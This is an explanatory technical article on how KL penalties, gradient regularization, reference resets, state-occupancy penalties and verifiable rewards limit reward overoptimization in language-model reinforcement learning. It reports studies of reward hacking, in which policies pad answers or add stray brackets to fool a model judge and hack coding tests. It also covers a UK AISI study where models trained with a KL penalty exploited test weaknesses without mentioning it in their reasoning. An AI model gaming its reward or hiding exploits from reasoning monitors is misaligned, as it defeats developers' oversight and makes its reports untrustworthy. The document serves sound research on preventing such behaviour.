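Ackermann and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared the KL penalty with an alternative that doesn't tie the policy to a reference. Gradient regularization subtracts the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\ J(\theta) - \gamma\, \|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

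Here $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the extra term. A large gradient means that small changes to the parameters change the reward a lot. The extra term steers training away from narrow peaks, where the reward drops steeply on all sides, and toward broad ones.

The argument for broad peaks assumes that similar responses deserve similar true rewards. If a few stray brackets raise an answer's proxy reward from very low to very high, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a broad peak seldom writes such pairs, so the reward model should be more accurate on its outputs. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous, normally distributed actions. Text doesn't meet those conditions, so the case for language models depends on experiments. In one of their experiments, with a half-billion-parameter policy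 and a gold reward model, strong gradient regularization lowered the reward model's error on the policy's outputs below its initial level. Neither a KL penalty nor reference resets did this.

To apply the method, the trainer computes the gradient, shifts the parameters a very small distance along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. In the mathematics runs, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

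The reward can also be wrong across a broad peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then favor the error and even cause reward hacking, and that a developer monitoring the gradient would see nothing unusual. They did not observe this, but it could plausibly happen when a reward omits part of the task. For example, if a verifier checks only the final number, small changes to bad reasoning leave the reward unchanged.

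### Instruction following with a learned reward model

For their main RLHF comparison, Ackermann and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, provided the preference labels for the reward models. It also judged whether a policy's answer beat a reference answer, so the win rates measure GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences rather than people's.

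| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty improved the win rate at every model size, by 8.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty only has the same effect as early stopping, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of these runs early, including the unregularized ones. If the two were equivalent, the first two rows of reinforcement learning results should be about equal.

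Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO instead of PPO and put the penalty in the loss, where its gradient can differ from the intended objective's. They also searched for a good coefficient at each model size. Gao and colleagues measured whether the penalized policy was better at the same divergence, which Ackermann and colleagues' win rates do not show. The newer results therefore do not refute the older one, but they do show that early stopping cannot always replace the penalty.

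Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in all three columns. More tuning does not explain its lead at 3 billion parameters, where Ackermann and colleagues tried two KL coefficients and only one value of $\gamma$. The size of the lead is less certain. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they ran the whole procedure three times, with new fine-tuned policies and reward models each time. The KL penalty's win rates were 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 percent, and gradient regularization's were 28.3, 29.2 and 40.2 percent. Gradient regularization won each time, but by only 1.6 to 3.2 points, far less than the 13 points between the KL penalty's best and worst runs.

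### Mathematics with a program or a model as judge

The KL penalty had opposite effects in a second set of experiments, on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with two kinds of reward. In the first, a program compared the answer with the known solution. In the second, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model read the problem, the correct solution and the policy's full response, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. Both rewards also included points for formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems, where a program checked the answers in every case.

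| Reward for correctness | Policy | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With a program as judge, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 7.9 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. When the judge was a model, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing to 1.9 percent accuracy, far below its level before training. In the smaller model's run without the penalty, the judge's scores rose steeply while test accuracy peaked early and then declined. The smaller model had begun to add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

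Gao and colleagues' curve may explain why the penalty's effect changes sign. A penalty reduces how far the policy moves in a given number of updates. This lowers the final true reward if an unpenalized run would end before the peak in true reward, but prevents a loss if the run would go past it. The peak comes sooner when the reward is easier to exploit. A program that compares numbers ignores stray brackets, so accuracy can keep rising as the policy moves a long way, while a small model judge becomes unreliable much sooner.

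The size of the coefficient fits this explanation. Ackermann and colleagues set it to 0.05, and a correct answer earned up to 2 points. According to the closed-form solution, a kind of response that scores 2 points higher than the rest will make up most of the outputs unless the reference policy produces it less than about once in $10^{17}$ attempts. At the optimum, such a weak penalty would restrain neither correct answers nor exploits. It probably affected these runs by slowing them, in which case longer training could still have ended in collapse.

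The evidence for this account is uneven. For the smaller policy with the model judge, the penalty's gain of 3.5 points is about as large as the variation between the three runs, and the results for the larger policy include no estimate of this variation. Ackermann and colleagues also did not tune the KL coefficient on these problems, so a smaller coefficient might have reduced accuracy less under the program.

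The penalty may not help even when the reward is exploitable. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested it on a programming version of Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number. The policies learned first from human examples, then from a verifier with a KL penalty. In every variant, more than 96 percent of their outputs were hacks, compared with 1 percent for the paper's own method, which combines verifiable rewards with human demonstrations. The hacked programs could share much of their text with normal ones and so stay close to the reference policy.

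Formatting also complicates the results when a program scores the responses. In the GSM8K experiments, a response could earn up to 3 points for its format but only 2 for the right answer. Ackermann and colleagues report that the half-billion-parameter policy focused too much on formatting when trained without regularization. With gradient regularization, it formatted its responses slightly worse but answered more accurately.

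Ackermann and colleagues found a different imbalance on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without gradient regularization but not with a KL penalty. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 steps. By step 1,000 it had fallen to 14.3 percent, while accuracy on the easiest fifth had risen from 87.0 percent at step 250 to 87.9 percent. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth reached 16.2 percent. They call the unregularized pattern reward hacking, but this is a loose use of the term, because a policy that solves fewer hard problems also earns less proxy reward on them.

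A better judge can also reduce exploitation. A half-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularization and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge became as accurate as an unregularized policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes.

### When reference resets helped

Ackermann and colleagues measured the effect of resets most directly on TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the comparisons used to train the proxy reward model and judged how often a policy's summary beat a human-written one. The researchers tuned the KL coefficient separately for runs with and without resets.

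| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points in three of the four setups. The smaller Pythia model with resets outperformed the larger one without them. Resets made no useful difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already won 82.5 percent of comparisons with a fixed reference. That model may have had less overoptimization to prevent, though the experiment does not test this.

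The benefit of resets was also inconsistent on AlpacaFarm, where they scored slightly above the ordinary penalty for the smallest model and below it for the other two. In the three complete runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets did worse than the ordinary penalty twice and better once (42.4 versus 38.5 percent). Resets also did not consistently improve direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

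Since resets loosen the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues tested whether gradually shrinking the coefficient would work as well. They kept the original reference and divided the coefficient by the stage number, which in theory leads to the same optimum as resetting. This worked better than a constant coefficient but worse than resets, so loosening the penalty explains only part of the gain from resetting.

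They attribute the rest to resets acting as an indirect form of gradient regularization. In a run with the smaller Pythia model, the gradient grew sharply after each reset and shrank once the reward had leveled off. As it shrank, the reward model's error on the policy's current outputs fell, so the next stage began with a more accurate reward. This pattern appears only if training continues after the reward has leveled off, so resets require a lot of compute. Stages longer than 200 steps gave better results, but 400 steps took too much compute to use routinely.

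Evidence from longer training is harder to interpret. When NVIDIA's team extended the first run of *Scaling Up RL* without resetting the reference model, its validation score on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces dropped sharply. With a reset, training recovered and scores continued to improve. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, and later stages changed the training data, the reward or the number of responses per prompt, so the recovery can't be attributed to the new reference alone.

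### Which training recipes still use the penalty

Several groups have stopped using the KL penalty with verifiable rewards. Ackermann and colleagues give the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, both from 2025, as examples. *Scaling Up RL* lists four reasoning projects from the same year: DAPO, VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork Open Reasoner. The practice has continued in research papers such as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), which follows recent work in setting the KL coefficient to zero for rewards that a program computes.

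Supporters of dropping the penalty argue mainly that it holds back learning. Long chains of thought move a model away from its starting point, so a penalty on distance also penalizes the reasoning that training is supposed to develop. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says these supporters consider the penalty unnecessarily conservative for this kind of task. The GSM8K results with a program as judge are consistent with that view, at least for the smaller model.

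Other developers keep the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite Kimi K2, another open model from 2025, whose developers kept it to stabilize training. NVIDIA's team argues that the reasons for dropping it apply mostly to models that have had no fine-tuning. Their own starting model could already write coherent chains of thought, so they saw less reason to let training move it freely away from that starting point. In their tests without a penalty, the variety of the model's outputs fell sharply early in training, and adding one with a coefficient of 0.0001 reduced the decline. They also say the penalty protects against misleading rewards, but they did not measure reward hacking.

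The case for dropping the KL penalty is weaker when a learned model produces the score. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it in this setting risks reward hacking. For example, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed when trained against a model judge.

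## Reward hacking that a KL penalty does not stop

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Some kinds of reward hacking need only a small move, so the penalty can work as designed without preventing them.

### Exploits that the reference policy already uses

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the reference policy's responses show some behavior, such as padding, and that training raises this fraction to $\alpha$. If nothing else about the responses changes, the divergence is

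$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

If a policy always shows the behavior, $\alpha = 1$ and the formula reduces to $\ln(1/q)$, which is 2.3 nats for a reference probability of 10 percent and 9.2 nats for 1 in 10,000. If the policy shows the 10 percent behavior in half of its responses, the formula gives only 0.5 nats.

Useful learning often requires much more divergence than this. In the PPO runs on a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model described above, the gold reward kept rising until the policy was 27 nats from the reference model. A penalty weak enough to allow that much divergence would also let the policy adopt eleven independent habits at once, each of which appears in only 10 percent of the reference model's responses.

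Averaging the divergence over prompts makes such habits even harder to detect. If the behavior earns extra reward on only 1 percent of prompts, always using it on those prompts adds 0.023 nats to the average. A controller that adjusts $\beta$ to hold the average at a target would hardly change $\beta$ in response.

The best reply is that a reward model should judge common behaviors well. Its comparison data usually come from the reference policy or a similar model, so labelers have seen many examples of any behavior that occurs 10 percent of the time.

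The reply holds if the labelers recognize the behavior as bad. But raters tend to favor longer answers. With the 0.41-point length bonus from the earlier example, $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that pads 10 percent of its answers, the trained policy pads 87 percent of its answers under the closed-form solution. The reply also fails when the reward omits part of the task, because more examples do not help a verifier that never checks the reasoning.

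A developer can also change the reference policy. If fine-tuning before reinforcement learning cut the behavior's frequency from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, a policy that always showed the behavior would have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the new reference. If the behavior earned 2 points more reward and $\beta = 0.5$, its frequency under the optimal policy would fall from 86 percent to 5 percent. But the developer has to know about the behavior to remove it.

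### Errors with heavy tails

A policy can also profit from a rare exploit while incurring only a small KL penalty, if the exploit's reward is large enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. They show that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

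A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

A normal distribution is light-tailed. Distributions whose tails shrink like a power of $x$ are heavy-tailed, and financial returns are a familiar example.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a policy whose average proxy reward is above $M$ and whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below $\epsilon$. They first prove this for distributions over numbers and then extend it to language models, where each step appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the proxy is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the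 average reward, and any gain disappears as the divergence goes to zero.

The proof constructs the policy directly. It takes all responses that score above a high threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. Each of these responses becomes more likely by the same factor, and all others become slightly less likely. The favored responses score more than $t$, so they add more than $t \cdot c/t = c$ points to the average. The divergence is at most about

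$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$$

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the KL divergence levels off at a constant. The logarithm grows more slowly than $t$ when the tail is heavy, so raising the threshold far enough makes the KL divergence as small as desired.

A Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, shows how small it can be. Let the probability that the error exceeds $x$ be $1/x^2$ for $x \geq 1$, which gives an average error of 2. Errors above 1 million then have a probability of 1 in a trillion and an average size of 2 million. Suppose that the new policy writes such responses once in 100,000 attempts. They add $2{,}000{,}000 / 100{,}000 = 20$ points to the average reward, and the divergence is

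$$10^{-5} \ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}} + (1-10^{-5})\ln\frac{1-10^{-5}}{1-10^{-12}} \approx 0.00016 - 0.00001 = 0.00015 \text{ nats}$$

If the errors had an exponential distribution with the same average of 2, raising the average by 20 points would take at least 7.6 nats, about 50,000 times as much.

Even at $\beta = 1$, the penalty in the Pareto example is only 0.00015 points, and the gain is 20. No value of $\beta$ corrects this, because a heavy tail makes the normalizing sum $Z$ in the closed-form solution infinite, and the objective has no maximum.

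This change does not raise the true reward. When the true reward is light-tailed, the second result applies to it, so a policy with almost no divergence can have a true reward no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for unlimited proxy reward with no improvement in true reward.

They also show that the problem is not specific to KL divergence. It can arise without training a policy, when one keeps only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and its tail is sufficiently heavy compared with the true reward's, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to its level before filtering, since almost every response that passes a very high threshold does so because of its error.

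The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow, which might still raise the true reward. They are more worried about training with a fixed limit on the divergence, or with a controller that holds it at a target. Once the policy has found responses with enormous errors, it can make the errors even larger. To stay within the limit, it must then hack less often or give up quality elsewhere. When most of the average reward comes from hacking, giving up quality lowers the reward less than hacking less often does.

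### Whether reward models have heavy tails

The strongest evidence against this failure comes from Kwa and colleagues' own tests of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Only Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

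Sampling gives little information about the most extreme scores, so the researchers also used an optimization method to search for token sequences that Starling rates highly. The best one scored only 1.9 points above Llama's average response, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used this sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

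These results cover only two reward models, both small by current standards, and the search tested only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The results also describe total scores, while the theorems depend on the errors in those scores. Kwa and colleagues consider light-tailed scores strong evidence of light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if the rest of the score were also heavy-tailed and cancelled them out.

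Bounding the reward prevents this failure. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, as a verifier's rewards usually do, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats from the reference can raise its average reward by at most 0.009. Bounding a learned reward has a drawback when true outcomes vary enormously. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if developers clipped its reward.

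Light tails alone do not ensure a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. They acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence.

Their counterexample shows why it matters whether the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward. Suppose true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the rest it has normally distributed errors with a larger spread than the true reward. These errors are light-tailed, and the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for high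 proxy scores can never raise the average true reward by much more than one standard deviation.

This kind of dependence could explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though the reward models in these tests had light tails. High-error responses may contain features that people dislike, so selecting for error would also select for worse answers. Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

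### Small changes in behavior with large consequences

Many reinforcement learning agents take a long series of actions in an environment that reacts to each one, so a small change in the probability of each action can lead to a very different outcome.

If a reference policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, an agent that follows it for 1,000 steps makes the mistake in 9.5 percent of runs. If training raises the chance to 30 in 10,000, the agent makes the mistake in 95 percent of runs, but the divergence at each step before the mistake is only 0.007 nats. A penalty on the average divergence per step therefore barely increases. Even the total divergence over the whole run is only 2.3 nats.

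*Correlated Proxies* illustrates the problem with a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy decides how much insulin to give, and the proxy reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy trained on this reward gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range.

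The paper proposes to penalize differences in where the policy ends up. The policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi$, records how often the policy reaches each state of the environment and takes each action there, with later steps counting less. The penalty compares it with the reference policy's occupancy measure by means of the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a))^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

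Here $s$ is a state and $a$ an action.

This choice follows from the paper's strict definition of reward hacking, in which the optimized policy must get less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy's correlation $r$ with the true reward must also be positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Average vehicle speed counts as a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated in ordinary human driving. The definition does not limit how wrong the proxy can be in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

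From the correlation, *Correlated Proxies* derives a guarantee. Rescale both rewards so that under the reference policy each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call the results $\tilde Z$ for the proxy and $Z$ for the true reward. Under the reference policy, $\tilde Z - rZ$ has a variance of $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, switching to another policy changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Therefore $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \leq \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives

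$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy earns more true reward than the reference policy. For example, if a proxy has $r = 0.8$ and a policy raises it by one standard deviation with a chi-squared divergence of 1.25, true reward rises by at least 0.41 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

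The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare behavior more likely. A policy that always shows a behavior with reference probability $q$ has a chi-squared divergence of $1/q - 1$.

| Reference probability of the behavior | KL divergence | Square root of the chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 |

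A chi-squared penalty would also be large in the heavy-tailed example, where the policy's chi-squared divergence is about 100 but its KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. The guarantee does not apply there, because the Pareto error has infinite variance and the correlation is therefore undefined.

Exploits that the reference policy often uses still incur little penalty, but the guarantee accounts for them through the correlation $r$. If 10 percent of the reference policy's behavior scores well but has little value, $r$ is lower and the formula gives a stronger penalty. The developer therefore needs a reliable estimate of $r$, which requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behavior.

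The guarantee can prevent reward hacking but also prevent any progress. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs an environment in which some policy would improve both the proxy and true rewards, but no policy makes the bound positive. The result is worse for penalties on action probabilities. For any divergence in a broad family, and however the penalty grows with it, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

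### Experiments with penalties on visited states

*Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty by training a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those of the reference policy. The network's output estimates the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$, which the trainer uses to compute the penalty it subtracts from the reward. Training alternates between this network and the policy.

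The experiments cover RLHF, traffic control, lockdown decisions in a simulated pandemic, the diabetes simulator and a simple grid world. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher values are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, action probabilities | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
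|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than the reference policy. The usual penalty on action probabilities prevented this in every environment, but in the glucose and pandemic environments the policy performed about the same as when it started. Penalties on states and actions allowed real improvement in those two environments. In the glucose environment, KL and chi-squared gave similar results, so nearly all of the benefit came from penalizing states. The choice of divergence mattered more in the grid world.

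In traffic control, a chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse than the ordinary penalty on action probabilities, scoring −2.18. The researchers also chose each coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually cannot do.

*Correlated Proxies* proves that a KL penalty on states equals one on actions for a language model that answers a single prompt. This is because the state is just the text so far, and exactly one sequence of tokens leads to it. The paper's RLHF experiment could therefore compare only KL with chi-squared divergence. The reference policy earned a reward of 16.37. The reward after training was 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

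The equality no longer holds when a model talks with a user over several turns or calls tools, because the user's and tools' replies depend on more than the model's own tokens. The paper predicts that penalties on states will become more important for such agents, but it includes no test of a language model in this setting.

### Training against the worst reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition and ask how bad the true reward could be. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favorable one. For rewards on the standardized scale, the least favorable reward gives the policy

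$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]^2}$$

This bound resembles the earlier one, but it subtracts the square of the proxy gain from the chi-squared divergence. Any policy that raises the proxy must move some distance from the reference policy, and the subtraction removes this unavoidable part from the penalty. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a chi-squared divergence of 1.25, the guaranteed gain in true reward rises from 0.41 to 0.50 standard deviations.

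In states that the reference policy never visits, the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward can be, so a policy should avoid these states completely. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original method still visited some of them because the second network received too few updates to estimate the ratio well. Training that network more reduced these visits and improved the worst-case reward without changing the objective. The guarantee therefore depends on an estimate that is least reliable where the reference policy provides little data.

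Across the five environments, the new method had a better worst-case reward than the original method and remained competitive on true reward. The worst-case result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the new method trains on the same worst-case measure. A further test sampled 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic environments. In that test, the new method had higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

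Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. It did best when that assumption was correct and worse when the true reward depended on features missing from training. So if the proxy leaves something out, the set of rewards that the method protects against can leave it out too.

Neither method solves the problem of choosing $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They note that when the correlation is unknown, it is unclear which worst case is relevant.

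### Hacking that the chain of thought does not mention

A KL penalty can also make reward hacking harder to detect. Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of hacking. *Preliminary investigation* (UK AI Security Institute, June 2026) found that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack but mentioned it less often in their reasoning.

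They trained open models on programming problems in an environment with three known weaknesses. The instructions described these weaknesses and asked the model not to exploit them. Apart from a small part for formatting, the reward depended on passing the tests. They selected problems that the model solved less than 2 percent of the time, so hacking was by far the easiest way to earn reward. They used a variant of GRPO, with and without a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.02$. A language model checked whether each chain of thought matched what the response did. They called a response unfaithful if the two did not match, for example if the model hacked without mentioning it.

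With Olmo-3-32b, the KL penalty made the reasoning less faithful in all three pairs of runs, whereas the models trained without it hacked and described what they were doing. UK AISI also trained Qwen-2.5-32b once with the penalty and once without. About 70 percent of its reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it, so the penalty can't be the only cause of unfaithful reasoning.

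The researchers' explanation is based on how the penalty adds up over tokens. If the model can carry out a hack without reasoning about it, that reasoning doesn't affect the reward but still adds to the penalty. If discussing the hack moves the reasoning 20 nats from the reference policy, returning to ordinary problem-solving text would reduce the penalty by 0.4 points at $\beta = 0.02$, and the submitted code would still pass. The penalty therefore indirectly rewards reasoning that looks like the reference policy's, regardless of the final answer.

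Measurements during training fit this account. The divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower when the reasoning was unfaithful than in a run where the researchers rewarded faithfulness. A small penalty was enough, at only 2 to 3 percent of the total loss.

UK AISI found that applying the KL penalty only to the final output reduced the rate of unfaithful reasoning by about half. Subtracting 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, when a successful hack earned 4, made the reasoning almost completely faithful. The researchers are unsure whether this deduction is safe, because the model could learn to satisfy the judge of its reasoning in unintended ways. Neither change is meant to stop the hacking.

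Models whose reasoning faithfully disclosed their hacking also showed about three times as much misaligned behavior on separate tests as models that hacked without mentioning it. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons about hacking may absorb the behavior more deeply, but they did not establish the cause.

They also doubt how much the result matters for training commercial models. It's not public whether leading developers use a KL penalty, and those developers may have removed easy exploits from their training environments or trained their models to reason faithfully. The weaknesses in the experiment were simple, and the same three worked on every problem, which makes them easier to learn without reasoning. However, UK AISI notes that these weaknesses had existed in Anthropic's training environments. In a separate test, three commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, could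 almost always find known exploits without writing any reasoning, although they would not normally use them.

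## What verifiable rewards check and which errors they avoid

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can go to exploit errors in the reward, but it doesn't remove them. Verifiable rewards remove some of these errors by replacing the learned score with the result of a program's check.

*Tulu 3* named the method in November 2024 and described it as a simpler form of earlier work in which models learned from their own correct solutions or from the results of running their code. Its verifier gives 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The training data combined about 15,000 mathematics problems with about 15,000 prompts containing instructions that a program can check.

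### How a verifier reaches its verdict

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a typical verifier works in three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer. If the prompt asks for the answer in a box, the program looks for the box and ignores the rest of the response.
2. It normalizes the answer by removing differences that don't matter, such as spaces and currency signs.
3. It compares the result with the answer key. A strict verifier requires the same string of characters. A more flexible one converts both answers to numbers or algebraic expressions, so that 12/36 matches 1/3.

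Errors can enter at every step. For the word problems in GSM8K, the *Tulu 3* verifier takes the final number in the response as the answer. If a correct solution ends with "42 dollars for 3 people", the verifier extracts 3 and the response earns no reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. One audit they cite tested four configurations of widely used checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them.

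For a programming problem, the verifier runs the program in an isolated environment, usually with limits on time and memory, so that faulty code cannot damage the training system. It gives the program each test input and compares the output with the expected one. In the simplest version, the program passes only if every output matches, and a crash or timeout counts as a failure.

Developers often add a reward for format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part checks a boxed answer or runs code against tests. The format part checks whether the model has put its reasoning between specified tags, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns some reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the format part stops affecting the direction of the update once every response in the group is formatted correctly.

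Programs can also check whether a response follows some kinds of instructions. *Tulu 3* has a separate function for each type of constraint, such as a required keyword or a given number of paragraphs. These functions count and match text but do not test whether the response answers the question. With a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), the policy overoptimized the constraint checks and no longer wrote anything meaningful.

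### Errors that rule-based checking removes

A deterministic rule assigns the same score to the same response at every stage of training. It has no training data, so it doesn't lose accuracy merely because the policy's outputs become unusual. An answer matcher, for example, gives no points for the stray brackets and HTML tags that the model judge rewarded in the GSM8K experiments.

Rule-based rewards also have no learned bias toward a particular length or tone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards alone, wrote increasingly long responses during training, but the reward gave no points for length itself. A confident explanation does not raise a wrong answer's score, because the answer matcher never processes the explanation.

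The score is also bounded, so heavy-tailed errors cannot produce the unlimited gains described above. Under a pass-or-fail verifier, a bad response can score no higher than a correct one.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks partly because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates training. For general requests, which no rule can score, the final DeepSeek-R1 model still learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

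*Tulu 3* tested whether adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward improved results on GSM8K. The combination did worse than the verifiable reward alone, and the scores seemed to introduce noise. The test covered only one reward model and one task, so reward-model scores might still help in other settings.

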